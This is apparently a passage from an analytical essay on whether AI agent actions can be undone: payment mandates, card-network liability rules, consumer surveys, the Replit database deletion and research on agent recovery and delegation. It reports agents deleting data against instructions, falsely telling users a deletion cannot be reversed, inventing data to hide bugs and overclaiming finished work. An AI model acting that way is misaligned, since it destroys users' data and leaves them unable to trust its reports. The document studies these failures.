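| What she signed | Result of the checks | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| The final checkout, which listed the 13th | The purchase goes through | She approved the wrong date |
| Limits: this musical, 14 November, up to $450 | The merchant should reject the purchase | The agent tried to exceed her limits |
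| Limits: this musical, up to $450 | The purchase goes through | The purchase was within her limits |

Only the second record prevents the mistake. The other two could make a dispute harder for her to win, because they are signed evidence of consent to a purchase she didn't want. In the third case, she may have told the agent "the 14th", but the mandate doesn't include the date. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits, such as a date limit, but the agent has to include the limit in the mandate and the merchant has to be able to check it.

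AP2 treats the mandates and receipts as evidence for disputes. The specification doesn't cover how to use that evidence to resolve a dispute, or the rules for keeping and retrieving it. According to an overview on AP2's website, current payment systems cannot establish who is accountable for an incorrect transaction. The protocol helps establish what people approved, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss.

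Visa's programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, records consent through a similar sequence. According to Visa's developer documentation, the user adds a card, for which Visa issues a token, and normally sets up a passkey, a login credential tied to her device. She then approves a purchase instruction, which the agent needs to obtain payment credentials. Another Visa developer page says the instruction can later be updated or cancelled. The word "cancel" could mislead users, since cancelling an instruction is not the same as cancelling a purchase the agent has already made under it.

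Visa (2026) announced in July that AI agents were making live purchases from participating European merchants on behalf of cardholders.

Mastercard's equivalent also uses a token that identifies the agent. iProUP's *Mastercard presentó su plan para los pagos con agentes de IA* (2026) covers a presentation by Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's chief product officer. Mastercard registers the agent, verifies the user's identity, keeps a record of what they requested, and tells the merchant and the card issuer that an agent made the purchase. Lambert described the signed record as strong evidence for resolving disputes.

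### Who pays under the card networks' rules

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa introduced a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a TinyFish company newsletter, quotes Visa's rules as making the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The rules also require the cardholder to define payment instructions and acknowledge this responsibility.

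Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, appears to contradict this. It claims Visa has confirmed that its zero-liability guarantee, which protects cardholders from unauthorised charges, applies to purchases initiated by AI agents. Both accounts are second-hand, but they could both be right if the guarantee applies when a thief hijacks an agent and the responsibility clause applies when the cardholder chose to use the agent. In that case, the guarantee wouldn't help the owner with her ticket, though a customer who saw only the words "zero liability" might well expect it to.

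Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents as of April 2026, according to FBT Gibbons, so its ordinary rules on stored cards, authentication and disputes apply only by inference. In his presentation, Lambert asked card issuers to tell customers clearly that they are responsible for mistakes in the instructions they give an assistant. This doesn't clearly cover the owner, who gave the right date but got the wrong ticket. Lambert also said that agents and merchants can make mistakes and that customers should have some backing when something goes wrong.

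American Express has committed to covering erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*. If the owner's card and agent both qualified, she might recover the full $400 for a mistake that a Visa cardholder would have to pay for. The belief "my card company will cover it if my agent makes a mistake" may therefore be correct for only some of her cards.

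There is also little sign of a standard way to classify such disputes. TinyFish found no reason code for agent purchases in the public dispute guides of Visa or Mastercard, and no place in a dispute file for the content of a mandate. Visa's rules require companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days, but a confirmation shows what the agent bought, not how it interpreted the request. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, from the payment processor Worldpay, says fraud in properly authenticated agent purchases generally falls under existing rules, which place the risk on the card issuer. The wrong ticket is harder to classify because nobody committed fraud.

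### A $400 ticket for the wrong night

The owner notices the mistake the next morning and first asks the theatre for a refund. The theatre refuses because the ticket was non-refundable and the theatre sold what the agent ordered, but it may agree to an exchange. If it charges $30 to move her to the 14th, she pays $430 in total and sees the musical on the right night, which may be better than anything she would get from a dispute.

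Suppose the theatre won't exchange the ticket either, and she tells her card issuer that the payment was unauthorised. The issuer will probably reject the claim, since she gave the agent her card and asked it to buy a ticket for this musical.

She then disputes the purchase itself, claiming the ticket isn't what she agreed to buy. If the issuer accepts this, it credits her $400 and takes the money from the theatre through a chargeback. The theatre can contest the chargeback by producing the order for the 13th. If the theatre wins, she has lost the $400 again. If it loses, it doesn't get paid for the seat, and by then it may be too late to resell the ticket.

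Her chances are uncertain. The dispute right in Regulation Z gives her a better case than claiming the payment was unauthorised, but the theatre delivered what it had agreed with her agent. Goodwin warns merchants about customers who simply dislike an agent's choice but claim that the purchase was not delivered or accepted. The owner's complaint is stronger because she specified the date, but she would need a record of her request to prove that she did.

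Now suppose the agent paid by instant transfer from her personal bank account:

| What she tries | Credit card | Instant transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Refund from the theatre | $0, under its terms | $0, under its terms |
| Claim that the payment was unauthorised | Probably $0 | Probably $0 |
| Dispute about the purchase | $400 if the chargeback succeeds, otherwise $0 | No chargeback |
| Request to recall the transfer | Does not apply | $400 if the theatre agrees, otherwise $0 |

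With the transfer, she depends on the theatre twice, and it has already refused once. A stablecoin payment through x402 would leave her only the option in the first row.

She might also have a claim against the company that provides the agent, regardless of how the agent paid. Goodwin says existing law doesn't resolve disputes between users and providers when an agent exceeds its authority. The outcome would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Many people would probably not pursue a claim over $400.

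### Who consumers think should pay

Several companies have asked consumers who should be responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing. Riskified, which sells fraud-prevention software, ran one such survey, according to Chain Store Age, and Forkast reports the answers on responsibility. YouGov worked with a director at Visa to survey 1,000 Americans, and reported answers from the 42% who said they were likely to let an AI buy things for them.

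| Who should be responsible | Riskified | YouGov, first choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI platform | 50.8% | 33% for the company offering the service, 22% for the developer |
| Retailer or brand | 23.2% | Not reported |
| The consumer | 18.7% | 28% |

YouGov's 33% looks lower than Riskified's 50.8% because YouGov split AI companies into two options. Those options total 55%, so both surveys suggest that about half of respondents would hold an AI company primarily responsible. YouGov's respondents were divided about users, with 28% saying they should be the most responsible and 36% the least. About 420 people answered, so the difference between the service provider's 33% and users' 28% could be due to chance.

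The surveys also combine different problems. Riskified asked about an "unauthorized or erroneous" purchase, which could mean a thief taking over the agent or an agent misreading a date. As the owner's ticket shows, a bank may have to reimburse the customer in the first case and may refuse in the second. A respondent who named the AI platform may have been thinking of only one of these.

Respondents may have been saying what they considered fair or predicting who would pay. If they were predicting, about half of them were probably too optimistic about AI companies, since, as Forkast points out, payment systems and regulation do not currently make the platform guarantee its agent's behaviour. Answers about who *should* pay can't show whether people expect to get their money back, and YouGov did not ask about that in any of its five questions.

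Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports on an April 2026 survey of online adults in the US, the UK and Canada. Respondents expected the AI platform to be held responsible for a mistaken purchase, but they weren't confident that anyone would protect them. Their lack of confidence suggests that consumers don't widely believe agent payments are easy to reverse, although Forrester's summary gives no percentage for it.

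People in the payments industry sometimes describe consumers differently. Karen Webster, interviewing a Mastercard executive in PYMNTS's *Mastercard* (2026), says consumers have a "baseline expectation that they're protected" whatever happens. She may be describing habits formed by ordinary card purchases, which consumers have had the right to dispute for decades. Forrester's respondents were thinking about a purchase by an AI agent, which most of them did not want to allow. Both descriptions could be accurate, and consumers might apply their card habits to agent payments once those become familiar.

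A more direct test would give people the story of the $400 ticket and ask how much they expect to recover. Researchers could randomly vary whether the agent paid by credit card, instant transfer or stablecoin, and whether it misread the date or a thief had taken control of it. People who understand the rules should expect to recover more after a theft than after a misreading, and more from a card payment than from a stablecoin payment. If participants gave the same answer in every version, that would suggest they apply one general idea of consumer protection to every case.

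For now, people say they would be cautious about letting an agent spend their money. In YouGov's survey, 81% of likely users would not be comfortable with an agent spending more than $100 without authorisation, so most of them would have wanted to approve the theatre ticket first. Three-quarters of Forrester's respondents were uncomfortable with an agent paying on its own even within limits they had set. Like the students' wish to approve OpenClaw's email, this caution is only indirect evidence of what people think they could get back. Few respondents in either survey are likely to have used such a service, and their limits may rise after a few months of correct purchases.

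## When an agent says whether its own action can be undone

When an agent damages the shop owner's data, she can ask the agent whether the damage can be undone, whereas to recover the price of a wrong ticket she has to ask a theatre or a bank. Asking the agent makes sense because it is already open and answers in plain language. She also may not know whether it used an editing tool or a shell command, and its record of tool calls shows which.

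That record shows what the agent did, but whether the platform can restore the data depends on backups, permissions and retention settings that the agent may be unable to read. On Replit, for example, only people who can edit an app may restore its database, and only certain plans include scheduled backups. The agent's language model can still write a confident, plausible answer without checking any of these conditions.

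According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate agents, current agents learn what a tool does from a written description, and how their surroundings respond from what the tool returns. They have fragmentary information about their own abilities and limits. If the description of a delete tool doesn't mention backups and the tool returns only "success", the agent has no evidence about whether a copy survives.

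*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) identifies a related problem with asking models to predict their own behaviour. A model's initial training text can't include records of its behaviour, because the model doesn't exist yet. Similarly, the training text may contain little or nothing about a newly released undo feature.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, which organises events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit's agent. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. On 18 July, Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted his production database, although he had told it not to change anything without permission.

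According to Lemkin's account, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, that Replit's rollback did not support databases, and that recovery was impossible in this case. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Register dates his post about this to 19 July and LatestLY to 18 July, so he probably discovered the agent's error within about a day.

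Replit's documentation already contained a better answer. The Stack quotes its quick-start guide, which said that a rollback discards all changes made after a checkpoint, including "any database changes and AI conversation context". The guide also said that rollback affected the "entire development environment", which could have left a careful reader unsure whether it covered a production database. Replit did not yet separate development and production databases automatically. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that change after the incident, NDTV reported.

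The Stack suggests that Lemkin should have read the documentation. That is fair, but he had asked Replit's own agent about a Replit feature, and a customer could reasonably treat the agent's answer as the company's.

The answer would have been right for Claude Code, VS Code and IBM Bob, whose checkpoints don't restore databases. A model relying on general knowledge of coding tools could easily give the same answer about Replit. This may explain the error, but nobody has confirmed it.

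Replit said that the agent had "hallucinated", meaning that it made a false statement without a basis. Patrick Purvis, a spokesperson, told IT Brew that the company had fixed the problem by making sure the agent searched the documentation. This is probably the change that Replit (2025) announced on 1 August, two weeks after the deletion, which gave the agent direct access to Replit's documentation.

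Searching the documentation should prevent this mistake, because the correct answer was on a page the agent could have read. It won't tell the agent whether a customer has shortened her retention period. The answer can also change when the product does. Replit now leaves production databases out of checkpoint rollbacks, so the statement "rollback won't restore your production database" used to be false and is now true, although the owner may still be able to use a point-in-time restore. An agent working from the 2025 guide could now wrongly promise that a rollback will restore the production database.

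### Two false answers and their costs

Lemkin lost little because he tested the agent's claim. Suppose the shop runs on Replit with the default seven days of database history, and on 1 October the agent deletes the discounts of 40 trade customers. It tells the owner that nobody can restore them. She believes it and spends a week phoning customers and re-entering the discounts. On 9 October, a friend tells her about point-in-time restore, but the history no longer goes back to 1 October.

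The agent's statement was false when she read it but had become true by the time she checked. Recovery would already have been harder on the third day than on the first, because restoring the whole database would have erased any new orders and the discounts she had re-entered.

An agent can also make the opposite error and say, before it acts, that an action can be undone when it can't. Suppose the agent asks, "Shall I clear out the old customer records? You can always roll back," but the rollback doesn't cover the production database. The owner might refuse if she knew this, but she approves the deletion because of the agent's assurance.

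| | "Nobody can restore this" is false | "You can roll this back" is false |
|---|---|---|
| Likely mistake | She gives up, or writes new data over recoverable data | She approves a deletion she would have refused |
| When checking helps most | Soon after the deletion | Before she approves it |
| Effect on her belief about undo | Underestimate | Overestimate |

In a well-documented case, Replit's agent falsely claimed that its action was irreversible. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also called its action irreversible, but Railway later recovered the data. Neither case involves a false promise of recovery. Fortune's (2026) account of how Alexey Grigorev's live database was destroyed doesn't describe one either, and traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out changes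 from start to finish. The idea that false promises of recovery lead people to approve harmful actions remains an inference, because no well-sourced incident supports it.

### Tests of how models judge reversibility

Researchers could test a model's judgment directly by showing it an action and the platform's recovery settings, asking whether the user could reverse the action, and then trying to reverse it. The model would need to see the settings because an administrator may be able to undo a deletion that an employee can't.

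The draft labels that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance are only weak evidence about AI judgements. When Sufi reviewed the disputed labels, he mostly moved them to classes where recovery is harder. This could mean that the draft made recovery look too easy, but an AI system had also proposed most of the ratings he approved.

Other experiments examine how agents act when an action sounds reversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes tasks in which an agent might, for example, cancel one record when another also matched the request. The researchers repeated three versions of the tasks with 13 agents, this time using a verb for a reversible action. Four agents acted more often in one version, by 21 to 44 percentage points, and three did in another, by 29 to 38 points.

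In the third version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user what they had done in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Some disclosures came too late. When the action was irreversible, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other matching record in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through.

These results suggest that a reversible-sounding verb makes some agents more likely to act. They don't show whether the agents can tell which actions are reversible. If a tool named "archive" permanently deleted records, an agent that relied on the name could use it too readily and wrongly tell the user that the action can be undone.

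The newest models did much better in a related set of tasks, where the agent had to work out whether anything depended on the record it was about to act on. Three recent Claude and GPT models always acted when nothing depended on the record and never acted when something did. In one set of runs, they opened the dependent records 86% to 100% of the time. They seem to check well when they can open the relevant records, but they can't open a provider's hidden backups.

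### Whether agents return to an earlier state

An agent may be right that an action is reversible and still fail to reverse it. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with computer-use agents, which work from screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard. The agents used ordinary desktop programs on tasks from two existing sets, OSWorld for Linux and WindowsAgentArena for Windows.

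The researchers could not simply compare screenshots, because a hidden settings file may have changed while the screen looks the same. They built each case in four steps:

1. They recorded an agent completing a task, then repeated its actions three times and kept the recording only if the task succeeded every time.
2. They returned to a moment in the recording and had the same model take a wrong turn that made the task fail.
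3. They let the agent act for a limited number of steps.
4. They replayed the rest of the original actions. The agent had recovered if the task now succeeded and the screen had also matched the earlier one almost exactly.

Suppose the task is to change a kettle's price in a spreadsheet and save the file. If a mistaken step deletes a row, the original clicks will land on the wrong cells unless the agent restores the row.

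The study used five models. The main Linux test had 120 cases for each model except UI-TARS, which had 60. The Windows test had 70 cases each for Claude and GPT-5.4, 50 each for Qwen and EvoCUA, and none for UI-TARS. The table gives average recovery rates on Linux, across three samples of cases, when the agents received no instruction to go back:

| Model | Up to 2 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
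| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (computer use) | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

These low rates measure how often agents go back unprompted, not how well they can. The agents still had the original task, and an agent that fixed the mistake and moved on would no longer match the earlier screen. That may be why the three best models scored worse with more steps.

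When the researchers told the agents to restore the earlier state and showed them a screenshot of it, recovery rates rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points across both systems. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Qwen gained the most. None of the models recovered every time, so an owner who tells an agent to put everything back should still check the result.

The mistakes agents make after a failed recovery are the most relevant to what they tell users. In one case, an agent had to return to a screen with a font menu open. It ended up with a terminal window covering the document, but scrolled down to look for Times New Roman as if the menu were open. Bang and colleagues call this a state-tracking failure, in which the agent acts on the assumption that it has restored the earlier state. If the user had asked then whether the recovery had worked, the agent might well have said yes, though the researchers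 didn't ask it.

Adding recovery had small, mixed effects on success rates in full tasks. Claude's rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. These differences are weak evidence because each condition was run only twice and the results varied by a similar amount. All the experiments took place in isolated virtual machines, so no agent had to deal with a payment or message that had reached someone else.

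### Reports of finished repairs

An agent that says "I've restored the discounts" is claiming to have completed a piece of work, and there is more evidence about such claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 (69.3%) of the false or unsupported claims in coding agents' reports overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two of its tests passed and it reported, "All tasks complete." For some tables, though, the code stopped before the step that ensured the indexes existed.

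Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents can build other agents, and compared their final reports with the recorded actions. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or only partial success. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

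The Replit agent's answer is a reason not to extend this too far. An agent may be right when it says "I failed to finish," which describes its own work, and wrong when it says "nobody can restore this," which is a claim about the platform.

How often users receive false reports is harder to establish. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of episodes of misaligned behaviour. This is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions. The paper also cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. A main agent could therefore tell the owner that her files have been restored only because a subagent said so.

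### Mistake or deception

Lemkin asked publicly why Replit had lied. Fortune (2025) left open whether the agent had fabricated its answer or lacked information about the recovery options, and Replit called the answer a hallucination. A false statement is a mistake if the agent had no usable information contradicting it. To call it deception, an investigator would need evidence that the agent had such information and made the statement to mislead.

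*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) reviews evidence that a language model can contain information about its own errors that it cannot use when assessing itself. So if researchers found signs inside a model that an answer was wrong, this would not prove that the model could have given the right one.

The record of the session and repeated tests would help:

| Finding | What it would suggest |
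|---|---|
| The agent never looked up checkpoints or documentation before answering | A guess |
| The agent gives both answers when researchers repeat the situation | A guess |
| The agent had read that rollback restores databases, then denied it | Deception, or a failure to use what it had read |
| The agent gives the false answer mainly when the truth would expose a mistake | Deception |

Outsiders can't apply these tests to the Replit case, because Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The public evidence about the agent's claim fits a mistake better than deception, because telling a customer that his data is gone forever makes a deletion look worse. Lemkin's other complaints suggest deception more strongly. He said the agent had hidden bugs by inventing data and reports, which would have made its work look better than it was.

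The agent's later explanations add little. According to Tom's Hardware, it said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when Lemkin asked, rated the damage 95 out of 100. These were replies to an angry customer's questions, and a model can produce a confession as easily as any other plausible text. Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a really bad idea.

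Asking the agent "Are you sure?" is also a weak check. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* describes an experiment in which models readily changed low-confidence answers after contrary advice, but resisted when their confidence was above a certain level. So if the agent changes its answer about the discounts, the owner may have learned only that it was unsure.

### Checking without the agent's word

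Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that Lemkin got his data back by going against the agent's advice. An owner in that position should first stop the agent from making more changes, since a failed repair could overwrite recoverable data. She can then check the platform's own list of checkpoints and backups and read the current documentation for the kind of data she lost. If neither shows a way to recover it, she can ask the provider, which may hold copies that she and the agent can't see, as Railway did.

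A trial restore is stronger evidence than any of these, provided it doesn't change the current data. According to Neon, Replit's database provider, Replit users can preview an earlier version of an app in a temporary environment. Replit loads the code from a checkpoint and connects it to a separate branch of the database from the same moment. The current app changes only if the user then chooses to roll back.

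The owner could use such a preview to look up a few discounts she remembers and the last order before the deletion. If they are there, the agent was wrong to say that nobody could restore them. If they are missing, this checkpoint doesn't contain them, but another backup might.

She can also prepare for recovery before a risky change. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that companies should use an ordinary script for critical tasks such as database updates, because a script follows known steps. Before a change, the script can also create an "undo file" that records the original state or the exact operation that would reverse it. The owner could have the script change a copy of her customer records, apply the undo file and compare the result with the original. If the agent's promise of a rollback is false, she will find out before the live records change.

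## Whether overestimating undo leads to riskier delegation

An owner who has tried an undo file on a copy of her records knows what she can recover before the agent touches the originals. Someone who relies on an untested rewind button may hand over work that she would otherwise have kept. For an overestimate of undo to cause losses in this way, four claims have to hold:

1. Some users believe that undo covers more than it does.
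2. Because they believe an action is recoverable, they delegate more or check less.
3. Part of what they add lies outside the recovery boundary.
4. The resulting losses exceed what undo saves.

No study appears to have tested all four claims on the same people. Evidence that users overestimate undo comes from isolated cases and similar technologies. Other findings suggest that users are cautious. The students studied by Pochampally and colleagues wanted to approve OpenClaw's email, and most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents were reluctant to allow deletions.

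The best-known accidents don't connect the belief with delegation either. In the PocketOS and Replit cases, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

### Risk compensation and mistaken belief

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when something offers protection. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, have followed the car in front more closely. The effect usually cancels only part of a safety measure's benefit, and researchers still disagree about how much it matters.

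In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) apply the idea to agent developers. They consider an agent that estimates how well a proposed action matches what the user wants, acts if the estimate is above a cutoff, and otherwise asks the user. Constant questions train users to approve without reading, so the developer has a reason to reduce them. If mistakes are easy to reverse, the developer may lower the cutoff, letting the agent guess more often and rely on rollback to repair the results. The developer gets a smoother product while somebody else bears the consequences of its failures, which economists call moral hazard.

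If the developer lowered the cutoff for every action, the agent would also guess more often before actions such as paying a holding deposit on a flat, which a rollback cannot return. Bhatia and Neuman therefore propose tying the cutoff to how reversible an action is. They also propose counting every rollback permanently against the agent's reputation, as aviation safety programmes record near misses. They present the moral hazard as a hypothesis and say they have not measured it.

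Developers can lower the cutoff, and users can take more risk, while knowing exactly what rollback restores. The shop owner has a good reason to let her agent rewrite the price list unwatched if rewind will restore it. But if she lets it email customers because she thinks rewind will withdraw the messages, she is relying on protection she doesn't have. She delegates more because of undo in both cases, but only the email case would support the overestimate hypothesis.

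### Approval without close review

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The seven types included reading sensitive files and running destructive commands. The researchers recruited respondents through social media, referrals and a paid research platform.

Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could be due to chance.

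Respondents who gave agents more autonomy also tended to report more approval of this kind. The researchers compared how much autonomy respondents gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, with how they handled the seven types of action, and found a significant positive correlation in 48 of the 77 pairs. Respondents who gave more autonomy did not report using more safeguards to compensate.

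These are self-reports from a single point in time, and approving a familiar, harmless action at a glance can be sensible. Wu and colleagues also don't report asking whether respondents thought they could undo the actions they approved. They did ask what would make respondents willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 answers into four categories, which could overlap:

| What respondents wanted | Share of answers |
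|---|---:|
| Reliable agents, which get the work right | 66% |
| Observable agents, which show what they do and why | 35% |
| Bounded agents, which work within permissions and other limits | 34% |
| Reversible agents, whose mistakes users can limit or undo | 19% |

In all, 59% of the answers asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible, but reversibility was the least common of the four requests. One respondent wanted to know that "every change could be cleanly reverted when something goes wrong".

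The answers suggest that some developers expect reversibility to affect what they delegate. They don't show that anyone misjudges what undo can reverse. A developer who asks for clean rollback probably thinks her agent lacks it, since she would have little reason to ask if she believed undo already covered everything.

Better knowledge might not make people more careful. Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long respondents had used agents. This gives little reason to expect that a developer who learns what undo doesn't reverse will start reading every request, though it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

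Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of behaviour instead of survey answers. It covers interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the rate was over 40%.

A user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 before the results came out in February. The most experienced users were therefore unusually heavy ones, and may have differed from the others from the start. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so part of the increase may come from people gradually changing the settings to suit themselves.

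Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That can work well for a long editing job, which the shop owner can stop halfway, but it works badly for an email, which the agent may send before she reads that it is about to.

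### Fatigue, time pressure and earned trust

People may stop checking an agent's actions for reasons unrelated to undo, such as approval fatigue, in which they pay less attention to each request as more arrive. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research that found this kind of decline with repeated warnings. They did not measure whether developers also review less closely as requests accumulate in a session, but they propose testing it.

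Time pressure is another. Half of their respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others. They were asked about code rather than actions such as sending emails, but a developer in a hurry has the same reason to skip both checks.

Users may also trust an agent more because it has become more reliable. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the most difficult tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The improvement is approximate because Claude classified which tasks had succeeded, but people who see an agent succeed more often have good reason to interrupt it less.

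Each explanation makes a different prediction about a user who currently approves everything:

| Why she approves everything | If she loses the undo feature | If she learns what undo misses |
|---|---|---|
| She overestimates undo | Checks more | Checks more where undo doesn't reach |
| She knows what undo covers and relies on it | Checks more | No change |
| Approval fatigue | No change | No change |
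| Time pressure | No change | No change |
| The agent has earned her trust | No change | No change |

Most users probably have more than one reason for delegating. Researchers could separate these reasons by randomly giving people no undo, undo with its limits spelled out, or undo with only the label "rewind". If people who knew the limits delegated more than people without undo, that would be risk compensation. If people who saw only the label delegated more tasks that undo can't reverse than people who knew the limits, overestimating undo would be the likely cause.

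No experiment seems to have tested whether overestimating undo leads to riskier delegation. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria et al., 2026) comes fairly close, but it didn't vary undo. In the study, 73 undergraduates completed 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts and users. Fifty of them could use an AI assistant as well as the ordinary buttons, and the researchers told half of those 50 to rely on it as much as possible.

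Dizon and colleagues expected students to use the assistant less for operations that could destroy data. Students sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task and 0.25 per update task, compared with 0.39 for reading records and 0.35 for creating them, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers call the result inconclusive because message counts don't measure how carefully students worded their deletion requests. Deleting a record in an experiment probably also feels less risky than deleting a real customer's record.

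About half the variation in the students' use of the assistant came from differences between people. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in how much autonomy developers grant, where differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation and differences between activities only 2.1%. Such personal differences complicate any survey that tests whether overestimating undo leads to riskier delegation. A generally trusting person might both believe that undo covers everything and delegate freely, without the belief causing the delegation.

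### How much of the added work undo would miss

If confidence in undo leads people to delegate more, the damage depends on how much of the additional work undo can't reverse. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate comes from tool calls that customers' programs made through its public API, which Claude classified from their context. Privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand, but they checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

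The 0.8% figure is lower than the share of tasks at risk, because one task can involve many calls. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 10 calls would have about an 8% chance of including at least one irreversible call, and a task with 50 calls would have about a 33% chance. In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster in certain tasks, so the true share of tasks is likely to be lower than this calculation suggests. Anthropic could not count it because it could not link calls on its API into complete sessions.

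Programming accounts for nearly half of the calls in the sample and often involves editing the same files repeatedly. An agent that answers a shop's customers would make a very different mix of calls. Some of the calls in the sample may have come from tests with no real consequences.

"Irreversible" is also narrower than "outside the recovery boundary". For example, photos that Claude Code's rewind can't restore may still exist in a backup, so the 0.8% figure doesn't measure how often rewind will fail.

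Wu and colleagues' survey provides some evidence that people relax their checks on actions that file checkpoints don't cover. Of the seven types of action, respondents most often approved access to the internet, external APIs and connected tools without close review, and 36% did so often or very often. File checkpoints can't reverse changes an agent makes through these connections. However, the category also includes reading a web page, which changes nothing, so the 36% doesn't measure how many people approve emails or payments without close review.

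### When delegating more increases losses

Undo is partly meant to encourage people to delegate more. If the shop owner can restore her price list in seconds, reading every proposed change to it may take her longer than fixing the occasional mistake. Wu and colleagues recommend checkpoints and rollback so that developers can undo unwanted effects instead of having to catch every problem before approval. Delegating more and checking less can be reasonable for work that undo can reverse.

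A numerical example shows when this becomes expensive. Suppose the owner gives her agent 50 tasks a month without undo and 100 with it, and 2% of tasks go wrong. She averages one error a month without undo and two with it. Undo reverses every error inside its boundary at no cost. The table gives her average monthly loss, first if every unreversed error costs $100, then if errors outside the boundary cost $400 because they affect customers.

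| Share of errors outside the boundary | All cost $100: no undo | All cost $100: undo | Outside errors cost $400: no undo | Outside errors cost $400: undo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 10% | $100 | $20 | $130 | $80 |
| 20% | $100 | $40 | $160 | $160 |
| 50% | $100 | $100 | $250 | $400 |
| 80% | $100 | $160 | $340 | $640 |

When all errors cause the same loss, her total losses rise only if more than half of the errors fall outside the boundary. This break-even share is the number of errors without undo divided by the number with it, here one divided by two. If she also checks less and 4% of the 100 tasks go wrong, she has four errors and the break-even share falls to 25%. If she checks as carefully as before but errors outside the boundary cause four times the loss of those inside it, the share is 20%.

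The same calculation applies to Dix, Mancini and Levialdi's argument about an undo feature that works 99% of the time. If the feature fails to reverse 1% of errors and all errors do equal harm, people would have to make more than 100 times as many errors before they were worse off than with no undo, so the feature would almost certainly be worth having. Their argument is much more worrying for agents whose errors often reach other people.

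The table assumes that the additional tasks resemble the original ones, but overestimating undo affects which tasks the owner adds. Suppose 20% of the errors in her original 50 tasks fall outside the boundary, and these cost $400. If she knows what undo covers, she adds only edits to files it can restore, but if she thinks it covers email, she adds customer emails too, and 60% of the errors in the new tasks fall outside the boundary.

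| | Loss from the original 50 tasks | Loss from the additional 50 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No undo | $160 | No additional tasks | $160 |
| Undo, and she knows its limits | $80 | $0 | $80 |
| Undo, and she overestimates it | $80 | $240 | $320 |

She delegates 100 tasks whether or not she understands undo, so a study that only counted tasks would not detect the $240 a month that her mistaken belief costs her.

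She may still be better off than without undo, because the additional tasks save her time. If each task saves her $5 worth of time, the additional 50 are worth $250, more than the $160 increase in her losses. At $3 a task, they are worth $150, and she ends up $10 worse off. Averages like these are a poor guide for a business that a single bad error could close.

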